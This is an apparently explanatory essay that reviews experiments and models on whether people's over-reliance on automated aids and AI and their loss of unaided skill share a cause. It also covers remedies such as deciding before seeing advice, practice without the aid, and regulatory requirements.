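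The participants also tried four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. The share of correct answers was 95.2% on the easiest and 47.8% on the hardest. This difference is between problems, so it doesn't show a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, so the scores don't measure unaided skill either. The four figures may not describe the same group, since the first three match whole numbers of people out of 21 and the last matches 11 people out of 23.

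Most of the other results are self-reports. Participants remained confident that their answers were right, but on harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it. Someone who accepts an answer they can't prove may be over-relying, but they may also have lost the skill to prove it, or never have had it. Participants also overestimated their accuracy on the most complex problems, where the share who believed they were right exceeded the share who were by 34.6 percentage points. People who haven't noticed losing a skill can't report the loss, so even a much larger survey would have to test them without AI.

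## Evidence and arguments that the two are separate

Researchers rarely measure over-reliance and unaided performance in the same people. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch measured both in a 2012 laboratory study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Students whose aid did more of the work were no more likely to follow its wrong advice, but one of their manual skills seemed to suffer.

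### An experiment that measured both

Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range automatically, but parts of it sometimes failed. The student then had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to control the affected subsystem by hand.

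The students learned the task in one long session and passed a test on it. In another session, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups of 14:

- One group never had an aid.
- One had an aid that diagnosed each fault.
- One had an aid that also listed the actions to take.
- One had an aid that did all this and then carried out the actions, once the student had confirmed them.

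Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one more. The researchers had warned the aided students that this could happen and told them to check each diagnosis.

| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, list and automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who got the extra fault wrong | 1 of 14 (7%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
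| Control of oxygen by hand, first block to last | Improved | Improved | Improved | Slightly worse |

All three aids led students into commission errors, and the differences between the three rates could easily be due to chance. Only the aid that carried out the actions seemed to affect manual control.

The two effects also appeared in different parts of the task. Students over-relied on the aid's diagnosis, but after the researchers took the aid away, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. The loss of skill was in controlling the system by hand, and it occurred in the students whose aid had been doing that for them.

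Diagnosis may have held up because the students kept practising it. While the aid was right, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses. They sensibly stopped looking at readings that were useful but not necessary.

But students did not always take in the readings they opened. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

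Manzey and colleagues ran a further experiment with 88 other students, who all had the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted it, six had not checked everything, four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had looked at, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid.

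### Weaknesses of the result

With 14 people in a group, the commission error rates are very imprecise. Five errors in 14 is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 65%. If the true rates were 30% with the least automated aid and 60% with the most automated, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference more often than not.

The evidence on manual control is also weak. The difference between the groups became statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two less automated aids and compared them with the third, and it appeared in only one of three measures of unaided performance. The students had also learned the task very recently. Those who controlled the system by hand throughout improved, while those with the most automated aid did not, which is closer to never-skilling than to an expert losing an established skill.

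The students used the aid for two hours, whereas real operators use one for months or years. Manzey and colleagues note that they may therefore have underestimated the harm to unaided performance. A year-long experiment might also have shown a larger effect for the less automated aids, or for diagnosis.

The most automated aid did make students check less, which is the biggest difficulty for treating the effects as separate. Students with that aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other aids, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They also completed fewer of the necessary checks on the most complex faults. To verify the diagnoses of those faults, students had to intervene in the system and see how it responded, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip this step.

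The answer depends on how over-reliance is measured. Commission errors did not increase with the degree of automation, but complacency did, and it increased with the same aid that harmed manual control. The researchers did not report whether the students who followed the wrong diagnosis were also the ones whose manual control got worse, which would have been a more direct test.

In other experiments, commission errors did depend on how much an aid does. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, while another also recommended a response. Both made decisions worse when they were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. In 2007, Rovira and colleagues also found that wrong advice in a military command task was most harmful when the aid recommended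 a specific best decision.

### Does more automation worsen both?

If the degree of automation is a common cause of over-reliance and skill loss, people whose aid does more should be both more prone to over-rely on it and less able to work alone. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues seems to support this. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the machine worked, but became less aware of the situation and coped worse when they had to take over. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

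Seven of the 18 experiments measured both awareness and performance after a takeover. Both got worse with more automation in three, including the life-support experiment, and neither got worse in another three. In the seventh, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011), performance after a takeover got worse but awareness did not. The two outcomes therefore tended to match, as they would if they had a common cause.

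However, neither outcome quite matches over-reliance or lost skill. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness and combined them with other measures, such as quizzes about the state of the system. So the life-support experiment could count as one in which awareness fell, even though commission errors did not rise with automation. Performance after a takeover is also a poor measure of lost skill, because someone who is as skilled as ever may perform badly if they don't know what the machine was just doing.

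Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control rooms of industrial plants, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work at all. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that these four provide little support for the effect. In one of them, air traffic controllers did equally well on every measure at every degree of automation.

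Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews work through realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator, and varied how much of the work a computerised aid did. The crews' awareness improved as the aid did more, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they handled failures.

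Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the aid never failed. A valve in the plant did, and a working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. When the crews rated how far out of the loop they felt, their answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

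The valve objection seems the most serious for the comparison with deskilling, because people can't follow wrong advice from an aid that gives no advice. Wickens and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether the effect occurs in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). But the professional pilots in the icing experiment were more easily misled by the aid that did more. Expertise therefore doesn't always remove the link between automation and over-reliance, even if it weakens the link between automation and failed takeovers.

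Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "degree of automation" is a single thing that can go up or down. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy after trying it, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems on and off in many combinations that have no natural order.

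If they are right, the degree of automation may combine two causes. In the life-support experiment, an aid that only gave a diagnosis still produced commission errors, while manual control suffered only when the aid also acted. Perhaps over-reliance depends on whether the machine provides an answer, and loss of skill depends on which actions it takes over. Designers often automate diagnosis and action together, so the two effects would tend to occur together even without a common cause.

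### Different speeds

Over-reliance can develop quickly. In the follow-up experiment, six of 22 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, or about half an hour of use. When the first wrong diagnosis came after 20 correct ones, three of 22 students followed it. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that longer use made the error more common.

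The students had recently learned to diagnose the faults, so lost skill can't explain these errors. It also can't explain how easily the tendency changed. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. After the early failure, the first group checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered, but they kept checking.

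After a single surprise, people can therefore use an aid differently for at least two hours, but nobody loses or regains an established skill that way. An endoscopist who has become worse at recognising polyps will not recover that skill by learning that the AI missed one.

This is good evidence that over-reliance and deskilling are different states. It is weaker evidence against a common cause, because the same cause can act quickly on one thing and slowly on another. The experiment also covers only over-reliance, not deskilling. It was long enough to show how fast over-reliance comes and goes, but far too short to show how it develops over the years in which an expert might lose skill.

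### Losing skill without trusting too much

The insurance clerk who rightly accepts a better aid's suggestions can lose skill without over-relying on it. Gan and Gan's paper on human checking, the source of the measurement protocol described earlier, models an organisation that deliberately lets this happen.

In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays to maintain it, either by having them do some of the routine work by hand or by training them. The organisation also pays the full cost of any errors that get through. It knows that skill will fade, and it chooses the policy that costs least in the long run.

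A better checker makes skill less valuable while the checker works. The formula for combining evidence from a person and an aid shows by how much. For staff with only a little specialist skill and a 5% false-alarm rate, raising unaided d'² by 1 increases the share of errors they catch from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker in Gan and Gan's example, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest. The same improvement would still matter if the strongest checker failed, since it would raise detection from 21% to 37%. But the organisation would pay for the improvement every day and benefit mainly when the checker was down.

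The organisation therefore maintains less skill when it has a better checker:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker first fails, staff catch about one error in five, not much better than the one in eight that people with no specialist training would catch. The organisation starts to rebuild their skill at once, but this takes time.

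It would be hard to call the organisation careless for using the strongest checker, because it misses more errors during breakdowns in exchange for missing fewer overall. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During breakdowns alone, it misses 41.3% with the strongest and 23.0% with the weakest. Gan and Gan note that a low reserve of skill "need not reflect complacency".

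The staff don't over-rely on the checker either, because the model assumes that they combine its evidence with their own as well as anyone could. They lose skill because their employer has decided that the skill isn't worth the cost of keeping.

The model also includes a cause of skill loss unrelated to how staff treat the checker's output. If the organisation pays for only 30% of the harm from missed errors, it invests less in skill. With the middle checker, its staff then catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Changing the share the organisation pays would change how much skill staff keep, even though they use the checker ideally in every case.

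These figures come from a simulation in which Gan and Gan chose the costs and the speed of forgetting. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and an organisation using one might have reason to keep more skill when the tool improves.

More importantly, the model leaves out automation bias, which Gan and Gan treat as a different problem, so it can't show that the two effects are separate in real life. When a real organisation buys a better checker, its managers may cut practice and its staff may also start to defer to it, which would make the checker a common cause of both effects. The model does add to the clerk's example by showing that the managers needn't be over-relying either.

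### What a single label hides

Some writers object to treating over-reliance and deskilling as one condition because "deskilling" already has several meanings. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, reviews how medical writers use the word. Some mean that a skill fades because doctors no longer use it. Others mean that AI distorts doctors' judgement, for instance when a wrong prompt leads them to abandon a right answer. Still others mean that doctors lose their independence and merely approve the machine's output, or that trainees never acquire the skill. Heudel and colleagues also distinguish technical, cognitive, moral, social and semiotic kinds of deskilling.

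A single cause for all these kinds of deskilling seems unlikely, and whether deskilling shares a cause with over-reliance may depend on the kind. If deskilling includes distorted judgement, then a doctor who follows a wrong prompt is deskilled by definition, and the link to over-reliance needs no further explanation. If deskilling means only that unused skills fade, automation bias may have little to do with it.

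Germenis adds a kind of deskilling in which the doctor's skill stays intact but no longer fits the work. For example, a doctor might have learned to classify tumours by the organ they grow in. She still does this perfectly, but the choice of treatment now depends on a mutation that occurs in tumours of several organs. A test of whether she can classify tumours by organ without AI would show no decline, and more practice at it would not help her. Germenis argues that she needs a different test and different training.

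This example stretches the word "deskilling" a long way, and it may be clearer to say that her knowledge is out of date, but it does show the practical problem with broad labels. Gan and Gan make a similar point about people who take over from a machine. Three reviewers, for example, might all miss the same software error just after an automated checker has failed. The first has not been following the project and doesn't know what changed that morning. The second defers to the checker's last report, which wrongly cleared the code. The third used to be able to recognise this kind of error but no longer can. Their manager might describe all three as too dependent on the checker, but only the third needs to relearn a skill. The first needs a briefing, and the second needs a reason to look again.

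Researchers who designed automation were already treating over-reliance and loss of skill as separate problems in 2000. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) set out a way to decide which parts of a task to automate, and how far. It divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a designer to automate each stage to a different extent. The designer then had to consider how each choice would affect the people using the system. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use*, published the same year, describes the same model and lists four effects to consider: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

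A designer who follows this advice has to ask whether people will check each proposed system enough and whether they will still be able to do the work without it. Asking both questions is useful because the answers can differ. In the life-support experiment, the three aids differed little in commission errors, but the tests of manual control gave designers a reason to avoid the most automated one.

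Parasuraman and colleagues listed complacency and skill loss separately, but that is not evidence about their causes. They had good reason to do so whether or not the same design choice produces both. A car magazine may likewise rate braking distance and fuel consumption separately, even though a heavier car does worse on both.

### One cause with different thresholds

A person who drinks heavily may crash a car the same evening and develop liver disease 20 years later. One evening of drinking can cause the crash but not the disease, and doctors treat the injuries and the disease differently. Drinking still causes both, and someone who drinks less is at less risk of either.

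People who believe in a common cause can explain most of the evidence for separation. Perhaps a passive role makes people over-rely within minutes, as soon as a machine offers them an answer, but harms their skill only when the machine does nearly everything for a long time. The life-support experiment fits this account well, because the less automated aids produced only over-reliance, while the most automated one also worsened manual control. The different speeds fit too, as does the need for different remedies once the harm has occurred.

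This reply, like the structural argument, is too easy to fit to any result. If an experiment finds over-reliance but no loss of skill, a defender can always say that the researchers didn't wait long enough or make the role passive enough. To make the reply testable, the defender would have to say in advance how passive the role must be for each effect and how long each should take to appear.

The reply that a single cause has two thresholds can be tested even without exact figures. If over-reliance requires only a slightly passive role and skill loss requires a very passive one, any role passive enough to erode skill should also produce over-reliance. If researchers varied only how passive people's role was, and found one role that produced over-reliance without skill loss and another that produced skill loss without over-reliance, a single cause with two thresholds could not explain both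 results. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

The life-support experiment found over-reliance without any measurable loss of skill, but so far there is no real case of skill loss without over-reliance. No group in the experiment showed it, and the organisation that shows it in Gan and Gan's model exists only in a simulation. Vigilant pilots who never fly by hand might be a real example. If they caught every autopilot fault and still became clumsy at the controls, a defender of the single-cause view would have to explain how their role could be passive enough to erode their skill without weakening their attention. The natural answer is that they were active in watching and passive in flying, but that explanation relies on two causes instead of one.

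Effects that moved in opposite directions would be even harder to explain by a single cause, for example if supervisors got better at catching an aid's mistakes as they got worse at working alone. A high threshold can hide an effect and a slow process can delay it, but neither can reverse its direction.

A long study could also refute the claim about speed. Suppose an aid cuts radiologists' practice by two thirds and they over-rely on it throughout, but their unaided performance is still unchanged at the deadline the defender set. Gan and Gan say that stable skill despite reduced practice would suggest that skill fades only weakly in that task. The passive role would then cause over-reliance but not deskilling.

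Any of these studies would need far more people than the life-support experiment had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in commission errors from 40% to 60%, researchers would need almost 100 people in each group. They couldn't make up for smaller groups by showing each person many mistakes by the aid, because the follow-up experiment found that a single early failure makes people check more carefully.

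## Whether one remedy works on both

A remedy can test whether over-reliance and skill loss share a cause only if it acts on that cause rather than on one of the effects. Letting people see an aid fail mainly changes how they check it, and practice without the aid mainly changes their skill. Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a better test because it restores the part of the job that, according to the structural argument, the aid takes away.

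### Letting people see the aid fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the first remedy on 23 engineering students, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The students spent one session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session, they trained with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail, when it stayed silent during two of the ten training faults.

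In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the rates were almost equal (22% and 18%), apparently because the first group had now seen the aid fail too.

At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. The training had made students look at the readings more often when no alarm was showing, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues note the reverse result in a 2006 experiment, where students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but watched the system no more closely when no alarm was showing.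 *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in a similar experiment, which Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published in 2008.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, but these small experiments suggest that it can reduce over-reliance, though perhaps only for the kind of failure people have seen. If the benefit doesn't carry over from missed alarms to wrong diagnoses by the same aid, it may not extend to skill either. Bahner and colleagues did not test how well the students could work without the aid afterwards.

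*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives one reason to expect a benefit for skill. It proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, so anything that makes people check more should also help them learn. The theory still needs testing, and it concerns learning to judge claims made by other people or machines. That ability may not be enough to keep someone able to do the whole task alone.

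### Practice without the aid

Regulators in some industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe the rules for licensed reactor operators in the United States, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

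The minimum for reactor operators is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. Hours alone may be a poor measure of skill, since an operator could spend uneventful shifts watching automatic controls. The annual test is a better safeguard. Pilots' manual skills get less protection. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal flights and training, but the 2016 audit found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient.

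People can practise without putting patients or passengers at risk. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 study by McGaghie and colleagues in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. People may also be able to practise while an aid is available. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that skill was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning people kept doing than with how often they asked the AI for help. The researchers did not control how much people reasoned, so this association may not be causal.

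None of this shows that practice makes people less likely to accept wrong advice. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had recently spent a whole session finding faults by hand, and about three quarters still followed the wrong diagnosis, though they might have done even worse without that practice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering first, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

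| | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. The last column combines all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought rather than from answering first. The experiment did not test anyone later without AI, so it can't show whether anyone's skill changed.

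Yan (2026) isolated the decide-first procedure more clearly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, each trainee chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the student was disengaged and that the teacher should call on students at random.

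Trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing misleading advice had 60% lower odds of ending up with its plan and reason than those who saw the advice first (odds ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.55). When the advice was good, those who answered first did slightly worse, but the difference could be chance (odds ratio for a correct answer 0.82, interval 0.60 to 1.13). The results therefore don't rule out that deciding first makes people too attached to their own answers. Yan also invited the trainees to a test without AI about two weeks later, but this was a supplementary, exploratory measure, and twelve scenarios are very little practice.

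People who give their own answer before seeing the advice sometimes still abandon a correct one. Some of the British general practitioners and some of the pathologists in the earlier studies did this. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found the same in radiography. When the AI was wrong, participants were 4.8 percentage points less accurate after seeing its feedback than before, and the students among them were 9.6 points less accurate.

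It is less clear whether deciding first helps people's skill. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who answered first learned nothing extra from the AI's explanation. Together with the 2021 experiment, this suggests that deciding first reduces over-reliance but doesn't improve learning. However, the two experiments used different questions and people. *Verification Learning Theory* points out that the explanation in the nutrition experiments came from the AI, before people knew whether they were right. An explanation from another source might have taught them more.

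Deciding first may help experts more than beginners. A radiologist who has to read every mammogram before she sees the software's label stays in practice, so she might keep her skill even if the same procedure teaches a beginner nothing. Testing this would take months or years, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

Leaving out the answer might help with both over-reliance and the loss of skill. People in the nutrition experiments learned when they saw only an explanation, and students can't copy an answer from a tutor that withholds it. But a wrong explanation or hint could still mislead them. Gajos and Mamykina suggested testing whether explanations alone reduce over-reliance.

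### Experiments that measured both

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured both whether people accepted wrong advice and how well they later performed without help. They asked 628 online participants to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, then five more alone.

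An ordinary explanation gave reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation gave reasons why that choice was better than an alternative. In one version, the alternative was the choice a statistical model predicted people would make. For example, someone inclined to recommend pilates for weight loss might learn that running does more for cardiovascular fitness. The researchers also tried contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and with the participant's own answer, which had to be given first.

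| Help during the middle 14 questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the expected answer | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 54% | 41% |
| Own answer first, then a contrast with it | 59% | 43% |

(The percentages are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.)

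People scored eight percentage points higher unaided (p = 0.02) with an explanation that drew a contrast with the expected answer than with an ordinary one, but they followed just as much wrong advice. This shows that people can gain skill while they continue to over-rely, which counts against the idea that over-reliance and poor skill are one state. The two could still share a cause, because the contrasting explanation may have improved learning directly without changing that cause.

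The last row of the table tests the structural argument more directly. These participants had to produce an answer before they saw the AI's, yet they followed wrong advice as often as people with an ordinary explanation. Their unaided scores were four points higher, which could be chance. If both effects came mainly from moving from producing answers to approving them, we would expect a clearer improvement in both.

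A defender could reasonably reply that the test was unfair. The AI explained why its choice was better than the participant's own, even when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this criticism was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. The contrasts shown before a decision had a similar problem, because whenever the AI was wrong, the expected answer it argued against was even worse. A fairer test would have participants decide first and then see an ordinary explanation, and measure both outcomes.

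The experiment also tested beginners on the same day, so it concerns learning a skill, not losing one. The 58% somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong suggestions were exercises that people without expertise tend to choose anyway. But the AI clearly did some harm. On the questions it got wrong, participants with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it.

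A simple warning seems to have helped with both outcomes in another set of experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students diagnose a fictional disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in tissue samples. The students classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it. In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Those told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when working alone.

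The skill problem here was mis-skilling, which comes from accepting wrong output, so a remedy for over-reliance ought to help. The result provides little evidence about skills that fade through lack of practice, since a warning doesn't give people more cases to work on. The warning also wasn't a complete cure, because people in the third experiment who received one and then used the AI still made more errors than people who had never used it.

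Software could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. This is much like the insurance clerk's warning light, which would stop her commission errors but still deprive her of most of her practice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians, replacing inaccurate predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The clinicians worked alone only on the first three cases, so the study measured their skill before they used the AI but not afterwards.

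### What regulators require

The rules for reactor operators and pilots protect skill by requiring practice, while the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. Vicente and Matute similarly criticise current legislation for not specifying what competence overseers need.

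An employer could therefore teach its staff about automation bias, as the Act envisages, and still let their skill decline. A pilot could make the required landings and still trust a faulty instrument too readily. We can infer little about causes from this division between the rules, but complying with one kind won't necessarily deal with the problem that the other kind addresses.

Some medical guidance covers both over-reliance and skill loss. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports advice that training should preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided while adding knowledge of AI. It acknowledges no direct evidence of deskilling in this profession. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) examined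 nine regulatory and professional documents from Singapore and recommended, among other things, raising productivity without deskilling staff.

### What the remedies cost

People tend to dislike the designs that protect them. In the 2021 experiment, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. In the exercise experiment, participants who answered first felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a contrastive explanation immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of 214 people using AI to help them write, found that the most effective design did not increase mental effort, but users thought a different one was more helpful. An employer who chooses software by staff preference may therefore pick a less effective design.

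People who resist bad advice may also reject good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that, in an art task, people who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). By contrast, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors who are asked to think first can therefore still benefit from the AI.

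The biggest drawback is probably the extra time. The radiologist in the earlier example spent 200 minutes a day reading 50 mammograms without the software and 65 minutes with it. If she read every image fully before seeing its label, she would need at least 200 minutes again, and the software would no longer save any time. The hospital could still benefit if the software caught cancers that she missed.

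Maintaining her skill might take much less time. If she worked without the software one day in five, her reading time would average 92 minutes a day, and the hospital would keep most of the saving. Nobody knows whether one day in five is enough. Even if it is, she could still approve the software's mistakes on the other four days, since any case she reads then could contain one.

Gan and Gan estimate what it would cost their simulated organisation to always keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors when its automated checker breaks down. With the weakest and middle checkers, this requirement adds no cost, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, it raises the combined cost of errors and of maintaining skill by about 15%, though the exact figure depends on invented costs.
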